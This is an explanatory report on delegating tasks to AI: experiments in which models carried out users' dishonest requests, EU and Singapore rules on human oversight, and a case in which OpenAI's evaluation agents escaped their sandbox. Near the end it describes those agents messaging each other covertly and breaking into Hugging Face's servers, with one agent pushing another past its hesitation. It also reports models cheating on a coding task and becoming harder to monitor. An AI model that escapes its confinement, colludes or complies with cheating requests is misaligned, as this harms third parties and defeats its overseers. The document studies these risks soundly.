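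But an agent on a private machine can harm a stranger only by reaching the outside world, usually through a bank, a web host or a site like GitHub. Those services are easier to regulate than millions of home computers. They could require a verified contact for any account that an agent uses, and suspend accounts whose owners do not respond to a serious complaint. A determined harasser would find a host in a country without such rules. MJ Rathbun's owner, who read the agent's blog for updates and told it to be more professional, does not seem to have been that determined. The owner might have watched the agent more closely if GitHub had required a verified contact.

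## Experiments on delegating dishonest tasks to AI

MJ Rathbun's owner gave the agent loose instructions and told it not to ask questions. That owner may have been unusually careless, or people in general may behave worse when a machine acts for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested the second possibility. In most of them, people could earn money by lying about the roll of a die, and some participants had a machine report the rolls for them.

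### The die-roll task

In the first study, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the numbers, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In the traditional task, people roll a real die in private. Researchers cannot tell whether any one person lied, but a fair die averages 3.5, so a much higher average shows that some people did. Köbis and colleagues knew the rolls and could check each participant's report. People tend to be more honest when the roll appears on a screen, so this version may understate cheating. The task is artificial, but behaviour in it predicts fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive sales practices.

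About a quarter of the participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave all ten reports to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

- **Explicit rules.** The participant specified what the program should report for each face of the die. Cheating meant entering a rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6".
- **Training data.** The participant chose one of three sets of example reports. One set was accurate, one was sometimes too high, and one contained only sixes.
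- **A general goal.** The participant set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The program then altered the reports until they added up to a total between 35 and 60, depending on the dial.

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever kind of instruction they had to give. Among those who did, the results were almost the same as in the first study.

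| Method of reporting | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| No delegation | 95% |
| Explicit rules | about 75% |
| Training data | about 50% |
| General goal | about 15% |

The last figure needs some care because Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they set the dial to "maximize accuracy". Someone who picked one of the seven positions at random would have had a 14% chance of counting as honest. But if everyone had chosen at random, only one in six of those not counted as honest would have picked "maximize profit". The actual share was between a third and a half, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of counting cheats.

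### Why a vague goal might encourage cheating

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that most people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, or having others see them that way, and will give up some money to avoid it. Someone who enters the rule "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" asks only for money and leaves the program to find a way to get it. The person using the dial can then profit from cheating and still tell themselves or anyone else that they never asked for a lie.

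This explanation fits the order of the results but does not account for all of them. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% even when participants had to write explicit rules, which are not vague. The researchers had not expected this drop. Perhaps cheating feels less dishonest when participants write a rule once instead of entering one false number after another, or when the program makes the report for them.

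Another possible explanation is that participants did not realise the program would lie. The researchers asked a separate group what a program trained on each set of examples would do, and the most common answers were correct. They also relabelled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", which made little difference. The rolls were already fixed, so the program could increase the profit only by misreporting them.

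Outside the laboratory, ignorance is a better excuse because most goals can be reached honestly. A manager who tells a sales agent to increase revenue may sincerely expect it to find new customers, not to invent reviews. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) offers a reason why such expectations go wrong: people assume that AI will choose as they would. In its mathematical model, the AI does what suits the average person. Someone whose preferences differ from the average by θ loses θ² by delegating to it, but if she projects a share ρ of her own preferences onto the AI, she expects to lose only

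(1 − ρ)²θ².

If ρ is one half, she expects a quarter of the true loss, so she delegates too often. A scrupulous manager could similarly overestimate how scrupulous her agent is. She might give the same instruction, word for word, as a manager who hopes the agent will cheat.

Another possible explanation is that participants took the dial as permission, assuming the researchers would not offer a setting called "maximize profit" unless they were happy for people to use it. A later study gives this some support. Its participants wrote instructions in their own words and could be as vague as they liked, but only about 25% said they had intended to ask for any cheating. This was similar to the rate with explicit rules and far below the roughly 85% with the dial. Vagueness may therefore matter most when someone else supplies the vague option.

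Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so their case for moral cost rests on what people did. Whichever explanation is right, interface design had a large effect, and the researchers advise against designs that make it easy to claim ignorance of what the machine will do. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Köbis assigns responsibility to the user who encourages cheating, the developer who leaves out basic safeguards, and the design of the system through which people delegate.

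### Dishonest orders to humans and machines

The studies with the dial compare delegating to a machine with doing the task oneself, so they do not show that people behave worse with a machine than with a human assistant. To test that, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write one instruction for a person and another for an AI model, and found no evidence that people asked the AI for more cheating.

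The researchers gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus for doing what the writer intended. When an instruction called for cheating on every roll (one said "please cheat for the maximum"), 42% of the people obeyed, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for people with those meant for the AI, so differences in wording do not explain it.

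They then repeated the experiment with a task closer to ordinary life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then paid a 35% tax on whatever income they declared, which went to the Red Cross. This time people did ask the AI to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human agent. Human agents carried out 26% of the requests to declare nothing, while GPT-4 carried out 61%.

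A principal who asks a person to act dishonestly therefore runs a considerable risk of refusal. The human agents in these experiments had no licence to lose, unlike the estate agent with the cracked house, and many gave up a possible bonus by refusing. An employer who replaces staff with software may lose this check on their own conduct without noticing, because people and software produce much the same results when the instructions are honest.

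When principals could choose an agent based on its past reports, they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

### What safeguards changed

Köbis and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 and three newer models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) refuse. Without added safeguards, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the others with 98%.

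The researchers wrote three messages. The first said that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, the second that reporting a die roll inaccurately is dishonest, and the third that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. They put each message either at the end of the user's instruction or in the system prompt, a standing instruction that users normally do not see.

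GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating after any of the messages, wherever they appeared. The three newer models usually kept cheating unless the explicit ban came at the end of the user's instruction. In the tax task, the models cheated less to begin with, and the other messages also worked at the end of the user's instruction, except on Llama.

The most effective safeguard, a ban on the specific form of cheating added to the user's request, is hard to apply. Users who want to cheat will not add the ban themselves, so the company has to add it automatically, which requires anticipating how they might cheat. The maker of a tax program can forbid under-reporting income, but the maker of a general assistant would need a separate ban for every kind of dishonesty its users might think of.

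The researchers suggest that companies should also make it easy not to delegate. After trying the task with and without delegating, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do it themselves in future.

### Do people feel less responsible?

If delegation reduces the moral burden of a decision, people should want to delegate hard moral decisions even when they have nothing to gain. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) tested this with 5,639 participants. The choice was between two real donations, either $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant. The researchers carried out one in ten of the decisions that were meant to be real.

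In the larger of the two studies, 27.8% of participants delegated when the delegate was an AI and 18.3% when it was a person. Those who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than those who did not, and the difference was 0.24 points greater when the delegate was an AI. Delegation may not have caused the lower ratings, because people who already felt little responsibility may have been more willing to delegate.

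A better clue comes from a randomised comparison by Hüholt and Szech, in which some participants knew that the donation was hypothetical. When it was real, more people delegated to the AI (29.7% against 25.9%), but fewer to a person (15.9% against 20.7%). Participants who could delegate to an AI also rated AI's moral abilities 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale when the donation was real, although they had learned nothing more about AI. Hüholt and Szech think they were talking themselves into a convenient belief. The difference in ratings was small, but it is hard to explain as an honest assessment of the AI.

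The participants gave more flattering reasons. In the smaller study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, 4% expected a better decision and 44% mentioned responsibility. People seem to find in AI a respectable reason for avoiding a decision, and they may sincerely believe that reason.

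These results are compatible with the finding that people asked humans and machines for about the same amount of cheating. Köbis and colleagues made every participant write instructions for both, whereas Hüholt and Szech let people choose whether to delegate. The option of using an AI may tempt more people to delegate without making their instructions more dishonest.

In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, each participant divided $10 with a stranger and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, though this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% accepted the delay, and they gave the stranger significantly less. Participants who generally cared more about others were more likely to use ChatGPT, which Tontrup and Sprigman suggest is because such people have the most guilt to avoid. This finding counts against the explanation that selfish people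 simply liked the idea of using ChatGPT.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an earlier experiment with the opposite result. In a collective risk dilemma, members of a group have to contribute enough money to avert a loss to them all, so a selfish agent may hurt its own principal. In the die-roll task, a principal could only gain from a dishonest agent, which may explain the difference.

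### How much observers blame the principal

A vague instruction may also protect the principal from other people's blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about a user whose AI system made money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user's and the AI's blame separately, each from 0 to 100.

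When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the user's average blame was 87 and the AI's was 47. When the user told it only to make money, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal, and the user's blame hardly changed, at 49.

The user's blame fell further when Carro and Lagnado described the same hacking as the work of two components, a language model that planned it and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. In another version they added a developer who had skipped security tests, and the user's ratings dropped again. Participants seem to have divided responsibility among the parties, although the separate scales let them blame everyone fully. A defendant could exploit this by describing an agent as a long chain of components.

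The findings of Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to conflict with this. In four studies, about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. They divided responsibility between the members on a scale of 0 to 100. Participants assigned a human employee 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as the employee. The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that an AI has less autonomy than a person.

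Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly who had done what, including that the AI had chosen the crime. Nyilasy and colleagues instead left the cause of the mistake open, so participants had to rely on assumptions about who was in charge. Carro and Lagnado also found signs of the same assumption. When they reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts, the human received a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision. A principal may therefore be blamed less when there is evidence that the agent chose the wrongful method, and more when there is no evidence either way. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their studies (publish their plans in advance), but the effect appeared in all four.

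People give up nothing when they rate blame, and punishment may follow a different pattern. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) found in a laboratory experiment that decision-makers could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. Hüholt and Szech describe the result as lighter punishment for a bad outcome.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) found no such advantage. Participants could give up some of their own money to punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice. They punished selfishness less if the advice had encouraged it and more if the advice had discouraged it, but equally whether the advice came from a human or an AI. They did, however, hold people more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a human. The people being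 judged had made the selfish decision themselves, whereas those in the earlier experiment had delegated. An AI may therefore be a better excuse for people who delegate to it than for people who only take its advice.

Observers may also object to the use of a machine at all. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked people in Britain and the United States to judge ways of dividing money. Participants could earn a bonus by guessing the most common opinion, which encouraged them to report the general view instead of their own. They judged the divisions less appropriate when a language model had made them on someone's behalf than when a person had. They also thought it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model. Because participants were judging the offers, the results do not show how much people would blame whoever had used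 the model.

Participants in the study by Nyilasy and colleagues could only divide responsibility between the two members of the team, because the scale did not include a victim. The mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues could also blame the victim, and some did. The blame a principal receives could therefore depend heavily on whom else the jury is allowed to blame.

### Small stakes and replaced models

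Participants in the die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. Larger sums would increase the temptation to cheat but also the risk to conscience and reputation, so their effect on the results is hard to predict. The cheating had no obvious victim except in the tax task. Nearly all the participants in the Köbis experiments were Americans recruited through one online platform. The researchers excluded 298 of the 993 initial principals in the tax study, mostly for giving instructions that made no sense.

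The second die-roll study repeated the first, but the same team ran both, and no independent group appears to have repeated either. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the main results of a related experiment by Leib and colleagues, in which advice that promoted dishonesty increased it by about 15%. Their reproduction was computational, so it tested the analysis but not whether new participants would behave the same way.

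The results for human principals may well hold for longer than those for the models. Companies have since replaced all four models that Köbis and colleagues tested, and current ones differ widely. In the coding task used in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), when a teammate had posted no message, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. That task did not test obedience to a dishonest user, but with results this varied, it would be unwise to apply GPT-4's 93% to any model now on sale.

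Participants in the die-roll studies also didn't have to explain their choices to a boss, a customer or a court. People might use the dial more honestly if they expected to be questioned about it. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Anyone questioning a choice could at least start with the stored instruction.

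## The duty of human oversight in the EU AI Act

In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, nobody checked the machine's report before it earned the participant money. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require companies to have someone oversee the AI they use for certain sensitive purposes. Under Article 14, the company that supplies a system must build it so that people can oversee it, and under Article 26, the company that uses the system must appoint people who are able to do so.

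The Act calls these companies the provider and the deployer. The provider, usually the vendor, develops a system or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses the system professionally. Andrew, whose assistant booked his gym classes, would have no duties under Article 26 even if he lived in the EU, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal activities.

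### What providers must build

Both articles apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page first requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Riskier and more autonomous systems need more oversight. The provider can build the safeguards into the system, tell the deployer which ones to set up, or do both.

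The article then lists what overseers must be able to do. Applied to software that grades job applicants, the list would look like this:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults. A recruiter might need to know that the software reads scanned CVs poorly.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.
- Interpret the output correctly. A grade of "low" could mean that an applicant lacks a skill, or only that the software did not find it in the CV.
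- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 requires the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The list covers what overseers must be able to do and does not oblige them to review each decision, so a recruiter could have every ability on it and still reject 500 people without opening a CV. The article is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

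The last two abilities are harder to provide for an agent than for software that only gives grades. A recruiter can change a grade, but Andrew's agent could not undo the cancellation. Stopping an agent halfway can also do damage, for example if it has cancelled a customer's old insurance policy but not yet bought the new one.

### What deployers must do

Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They can choose how to organise this work. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

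The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists the deployer's other duties. Deployers must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and tell both the provider and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately, keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and cooperate with regulators. Employers must tell their workers before using such a system on them, and public authorities may use only systems that appear in an EU database. If the system makes or helps make decisions about people, deployers must tell them too.

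That last duty would have helped the job applicants in the Workday case, who had to guess from a pattern of rejections that software was involved. The logs would have helped less, because Derek Mobley sued more than five years after his first applications, and an employer that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted most of them by then.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. People can complain to the national authority, and many of those seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the part the system played. This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, although a fine goes to the state and does not directly help someone who lost a job.

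### A delay until December 2027

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices.

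The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. A provider that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers therefore have little official guidance on what "effective" oversight means in practice.

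The Act covers systems that were already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Which roles are high-risk

The Act lists eight areas in which AI may be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area count as high-risk, such as recruitment or deciding whether someone can have a loan.

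The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, gives detailed advice on the list. One of its examples, very close to Workday's Candidate Skills Match, is a tool that compares CVs with a job description and labels applicants "high fit" or "low fit", while recruiters remain free to overrule it. The Commission considers such a tool high-risk because recruiters use its scores as a main input, though an appreciable influence on the decision would be enough. Workday's argument that its customers make the decisions would not help a provider here. Nor could a provider avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, since the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and does not classify them as lower-risk for having it.

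A provider can claim an exemption for software that does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the software profiles people. A program that turns a recruiter's list of duties and qualifications into a job advert would qualify, but not if it also chose the qualifications.

Several of the agents in earlier cases would fall outside the list. Customer service is not on it, so a chatbot like Air Canada's would mainly have to disclose that it is an AI system. Nor is public procurement. According to a footnote in the draft, software for evaluating tenders does not count as recruitment software just because some bidders are self-employed, provided it judges the bid and not the person. If an EU member state copied Albania's plan for Diella, the software that chose the builder of a €190 million tunnel could escape the human oversight duty, even though that duty applies to software that shortlists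 job applicants. Procurement law might still require human involvement.

### Agents with general instructions

The list works best for software with a single purpose. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Suppose a bakery subscribes to a general office assistant, and the owner tells it to "deal with the applications" for a sales job. The agent ranks the applicants and rejects most of them. It has done something on the Act's list, although the provider sold it for office work and the owner never thought of it as recruitment software.

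Under the draft guidelines, the answer depends on how the provider has described its product. If the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses and the whole system is high-risk. An exclusion in the terms of service does not change this if the advertising suggests otherwise. If the provider has clearly excluded recruitment, the bakery may have changed the system's purpose, in which case it takes on the provider's duties. It would then have to meet Article 14's design requirements even though it cannot access the system's inner workings.

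Neither answer is satisfactory. The first could make nearly every general assistant high-risk because of what a few customers do with it, and the second puts an engineering duty on a baker. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, tells clients that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose, because the user decides what to do with it. This reading is practical but hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends.

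An agent can also take on a sensitive task that nobody assigned to it. If the baker asks it to clear the inbox and it finds thirty applications, it may rank them on its own initiative. Neither the provider nor the baker intended this, so a test based on intention is hard to apply.

The draft deals better with groups of agents. If one agent reads CVs, another scores them and a third writes the shortlist, the European Commission would assess the three together, so a provider could not avoid the rules by splitting the work into tasks that look harmless separately.

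These guidelines would not bind courts even when final, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the Act covers agents under its general definitions, not as a separate category, and calls its considerations "only preliminary". Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that an advisory body to the Commission discussed agents in November 2026 as one possible subject for future work.

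### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, thought it was the only formal framework anywhere that dealt specifically with AI agents. It is voluntary guidance for organisations, so nobody can be fined for ignoring it.

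Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises the framework's four steps. An organisation should assess the risks and limit the agent's powers, make humans accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train the people who use it. Mondaq adds that each agent should have its own identity, tied to a user or a supervising agent, and that organisations should divide responsibilities among their own teams and use contracts to divide them with suppliers.

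Singapore's framework does more to address automation bias than the Act does. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes the bias as over-trusting a system that "has performed reliably in the past". A more reliable agent therefore makes the problem worse, because its overseer gets used to finding nothing wrong. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of this tendency. IMDA, the regulator that wrote the framework, recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether the overseers are still effective. Articles 14 and 26 do not explicitly require testing the overseers.

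Checkpoints also suit the bakery better than a list of sensitive roles. Rejecting an applicant is serious regardless of who sold the software or how they labelled it, so the agent should ask first. The weakness is that the baker decides what counts as serious, and no regulator will check that decision.

### The evidence on human oversight

Much of the current criticism of such duties starts with Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green compared 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse.

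He thought this made the policies harmful as well as ineffective. A promise of human oversight reassures the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm it could not otherwise defend, and then blame the employee who was supposed to catch the errors. Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and let the public review both.

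Later experiments support his view of overseers. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose applicants for interview, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white applicants about equally often. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them in up to 90% of cases. Most of these participants were not professional recruiters, but *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre, reports a similar result for 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions, and were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they put their company's interests before fairness.

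Article 26 relies on training, which does not always make people reliable at catching an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on using AI. Doctors who saw sound advice from a language model scored 85% on a set of diagnostic cases, while those who saw advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%. The trial was small, and the doctors might have done worse without the course.

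These experiments concern recommendations, but an agent's overseer often has to judge a plan or a single step without seeing where it leads. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He and colleagues had 248 people supervise an agent doing everyday tasks such as making payments and booking travel. The participants' involvement helped in some circumstances, but a plausible plan could gain their trust even when it was wrong.

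### How often users approve automatically

Anthropic has published figures on how people oversee its coding agent, Claude Code, when their own work is at stake. Claude Code normally asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command, but users can turn these requests off. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. In a March 2026 post, Anthropic reported that users who left the requests on granted 93% of them.

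If nearly all the requests were harmless, people were right to grant nearly all of them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible for programmers who can see the result on their screens and undo it, but the figures cannot show how much trouble users missed.

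Anthropic responded to the 93% by offering a second model that approves safe actions and blocks dangerous ones. In a test, this model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. That may be better than a tired human would do, but Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", which a second model cannot provide.

### Two thousand actions a day

Even an overseer who never got tired or too trusting would run out of time. Suppose a company's agent takes 2,000 actions a day, such as answering customers, issuing refunds and changing records, and that a person needs two minutes to check one. Checking them all would take

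2,000 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 67 hours

every day, or the full working time of more than eight people. The company might as well have them do the work.

It therefore appoints one person, who checks a random tenth of the actions in a little under seven hours. If 1% of the actions are harmful, there are 20 a day, and on average two are in her sample. If she recognises half of those she sees, she catches one and the other 19 go through. The company has a trained overseer with a stop button, and on paper it may appear to have done everything that Article 26 requires.

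The exact numbers are invented, but changing them would not improve the result much. An overseer who spotted every fault in her sample would still miss 18 of the 20 faults.

### The moral crumple zone

When one of the 19 causes serious harm, people will want to know who was supposed to be watching. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish named this overseer's position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the company behind it.

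People often apply the idea to a crash in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

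A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. According to the Board, she had been looking at her phone, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She was therefore partly to blame, and she had more control than Elish's idea suggests. But the Board also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine almost always works without their help. Some months before the crash, the company had cut its test crews from two people to one.

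Uber answered for Herzberg's death in the sense that it settled with her family. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company with a crime. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

An employee who oversees an agent could end up in a similar position. If the harmful action was in her sample, the log will show that she approved it, and nobody will see the 199 others she had to review that day. The AI Act offers her some protection, because its duties fall on the company and include giving her authority and support. She could argue that her employer failed to do this by giving her two minutes per action. But that argument concerns whether the company broke the Act, and it might not stop the company from dismissing her.

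### When review can work

The company could prevent far more harm by having the same person review higher-risk actions instead of a random sample. Suppose that 100 of its agent's 2,000 daily actions move money, delete records or affect someone outside the company, and that these include 16 of the 20 harmful ones. The overseer could spend four minutes on each of the 100 in the time she now spends on the random sample. If the extra time let her recognise three-quarters of the 16 harmful actions, she would stop 12 a day instead of one.

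This is the best reply to Green's criticism, and Singapore's checkpoints are based on much the same idea. It depends on somebody correctly listing the dangerous actions in advance, and that list might not have included cancelling a gym reservation. Reviewing a small random sample of the remaining actions would help show what the list missed, and the company could occasionally insert a known error to check whether the overseer still notices.

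The actions also have to wait until she has looked at them. Checking a refund after the money has gone may improve the next one, but it is closer to an audit than to oversight. Waiting removes some of the speed for which the company bought the agent, so managers will be tempted to shorten the list or the four minutes.

Her power within the company matters as much as her time. Article 26 requires that she have authority, but a formal right to press the stop button is of little use if she has to justify the lost sales to her manager. The professionals who put their employers' interests first were probably responding sensibly to what their employers rewarded. An overseer is more likely to use her authority if she reports to someone other than the manager whose results depend on the agent, and if nobody penalises her for a false alarm. Neither article requires these arrangements, although a regulator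 could reasonably treat them as part of the "necessary support".

Selective review is also easier when the overseer can see why an agent acts as it does. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about similar reports, according to Uuk. If the trend continues, overseers will learn less from an agent's own account of its reasons and will have to rely more on holding back its actions.

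## Liability laws and bills for harm done by agents

An overseer can stop an agent only if she knows it has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion first, apparently without knowing whose agents were responsible.

The incident was unusually simple in one respect, because OpenAI had built the models, set up the test and run the agents on its own systems, which made it developer, deployer and owner at once. It also publicly admitted its part. Lawyers still disagree about whether it broke any law.

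### An attack nobody ordered

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards it puts on its public products, because it could not measure a model's hacking ability if the model refused to hack. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have no solution.

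Agents that were stuck found flaws in a program that OpenAI used to supply them with software. They used the program to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, where they looked for the answers to the test. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers, and got into its servers using previously unknown flaws and login credentials left exposed online. Most of the agents already had the correct answers by then, but they carried on because they wrongly believed the test also checked how they had found them.

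No human told the agents to attack anyone. Some of the agents recognised the problem, and one noted that what they were doing was "arguably unauthorized". Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system, but a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

OpenAI had some warning. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity crashed the program that supplied their software, but the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company repaired the program and resumed the tests. Knowledge was divided within a single company, so a lawsuit could depend on whether a court treats OpenAI as knowing what one of its teams had seen.

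### A hacking law written for people

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that if a person had knowingly used an unknown flaw to enter another company's systems, it would be a crime under this law. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, also stressed that the act must be done knowingly in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*: "it's that you knowingly hack a website".

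A crime normally requires that the same defendant commit a forbidden act with a guilty state of mind. In this case the agents performed the act, but nobody can prosecute them. Prosecutors could charge OpenAI or its staff, but both had meant the agents to stay in the sandbox.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that the law may still apply. One clause covers anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. OpenAI had given very capable models the task of exploiting software, deliberately reduced their safeguards and left them one restricted link to the outside world. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk.

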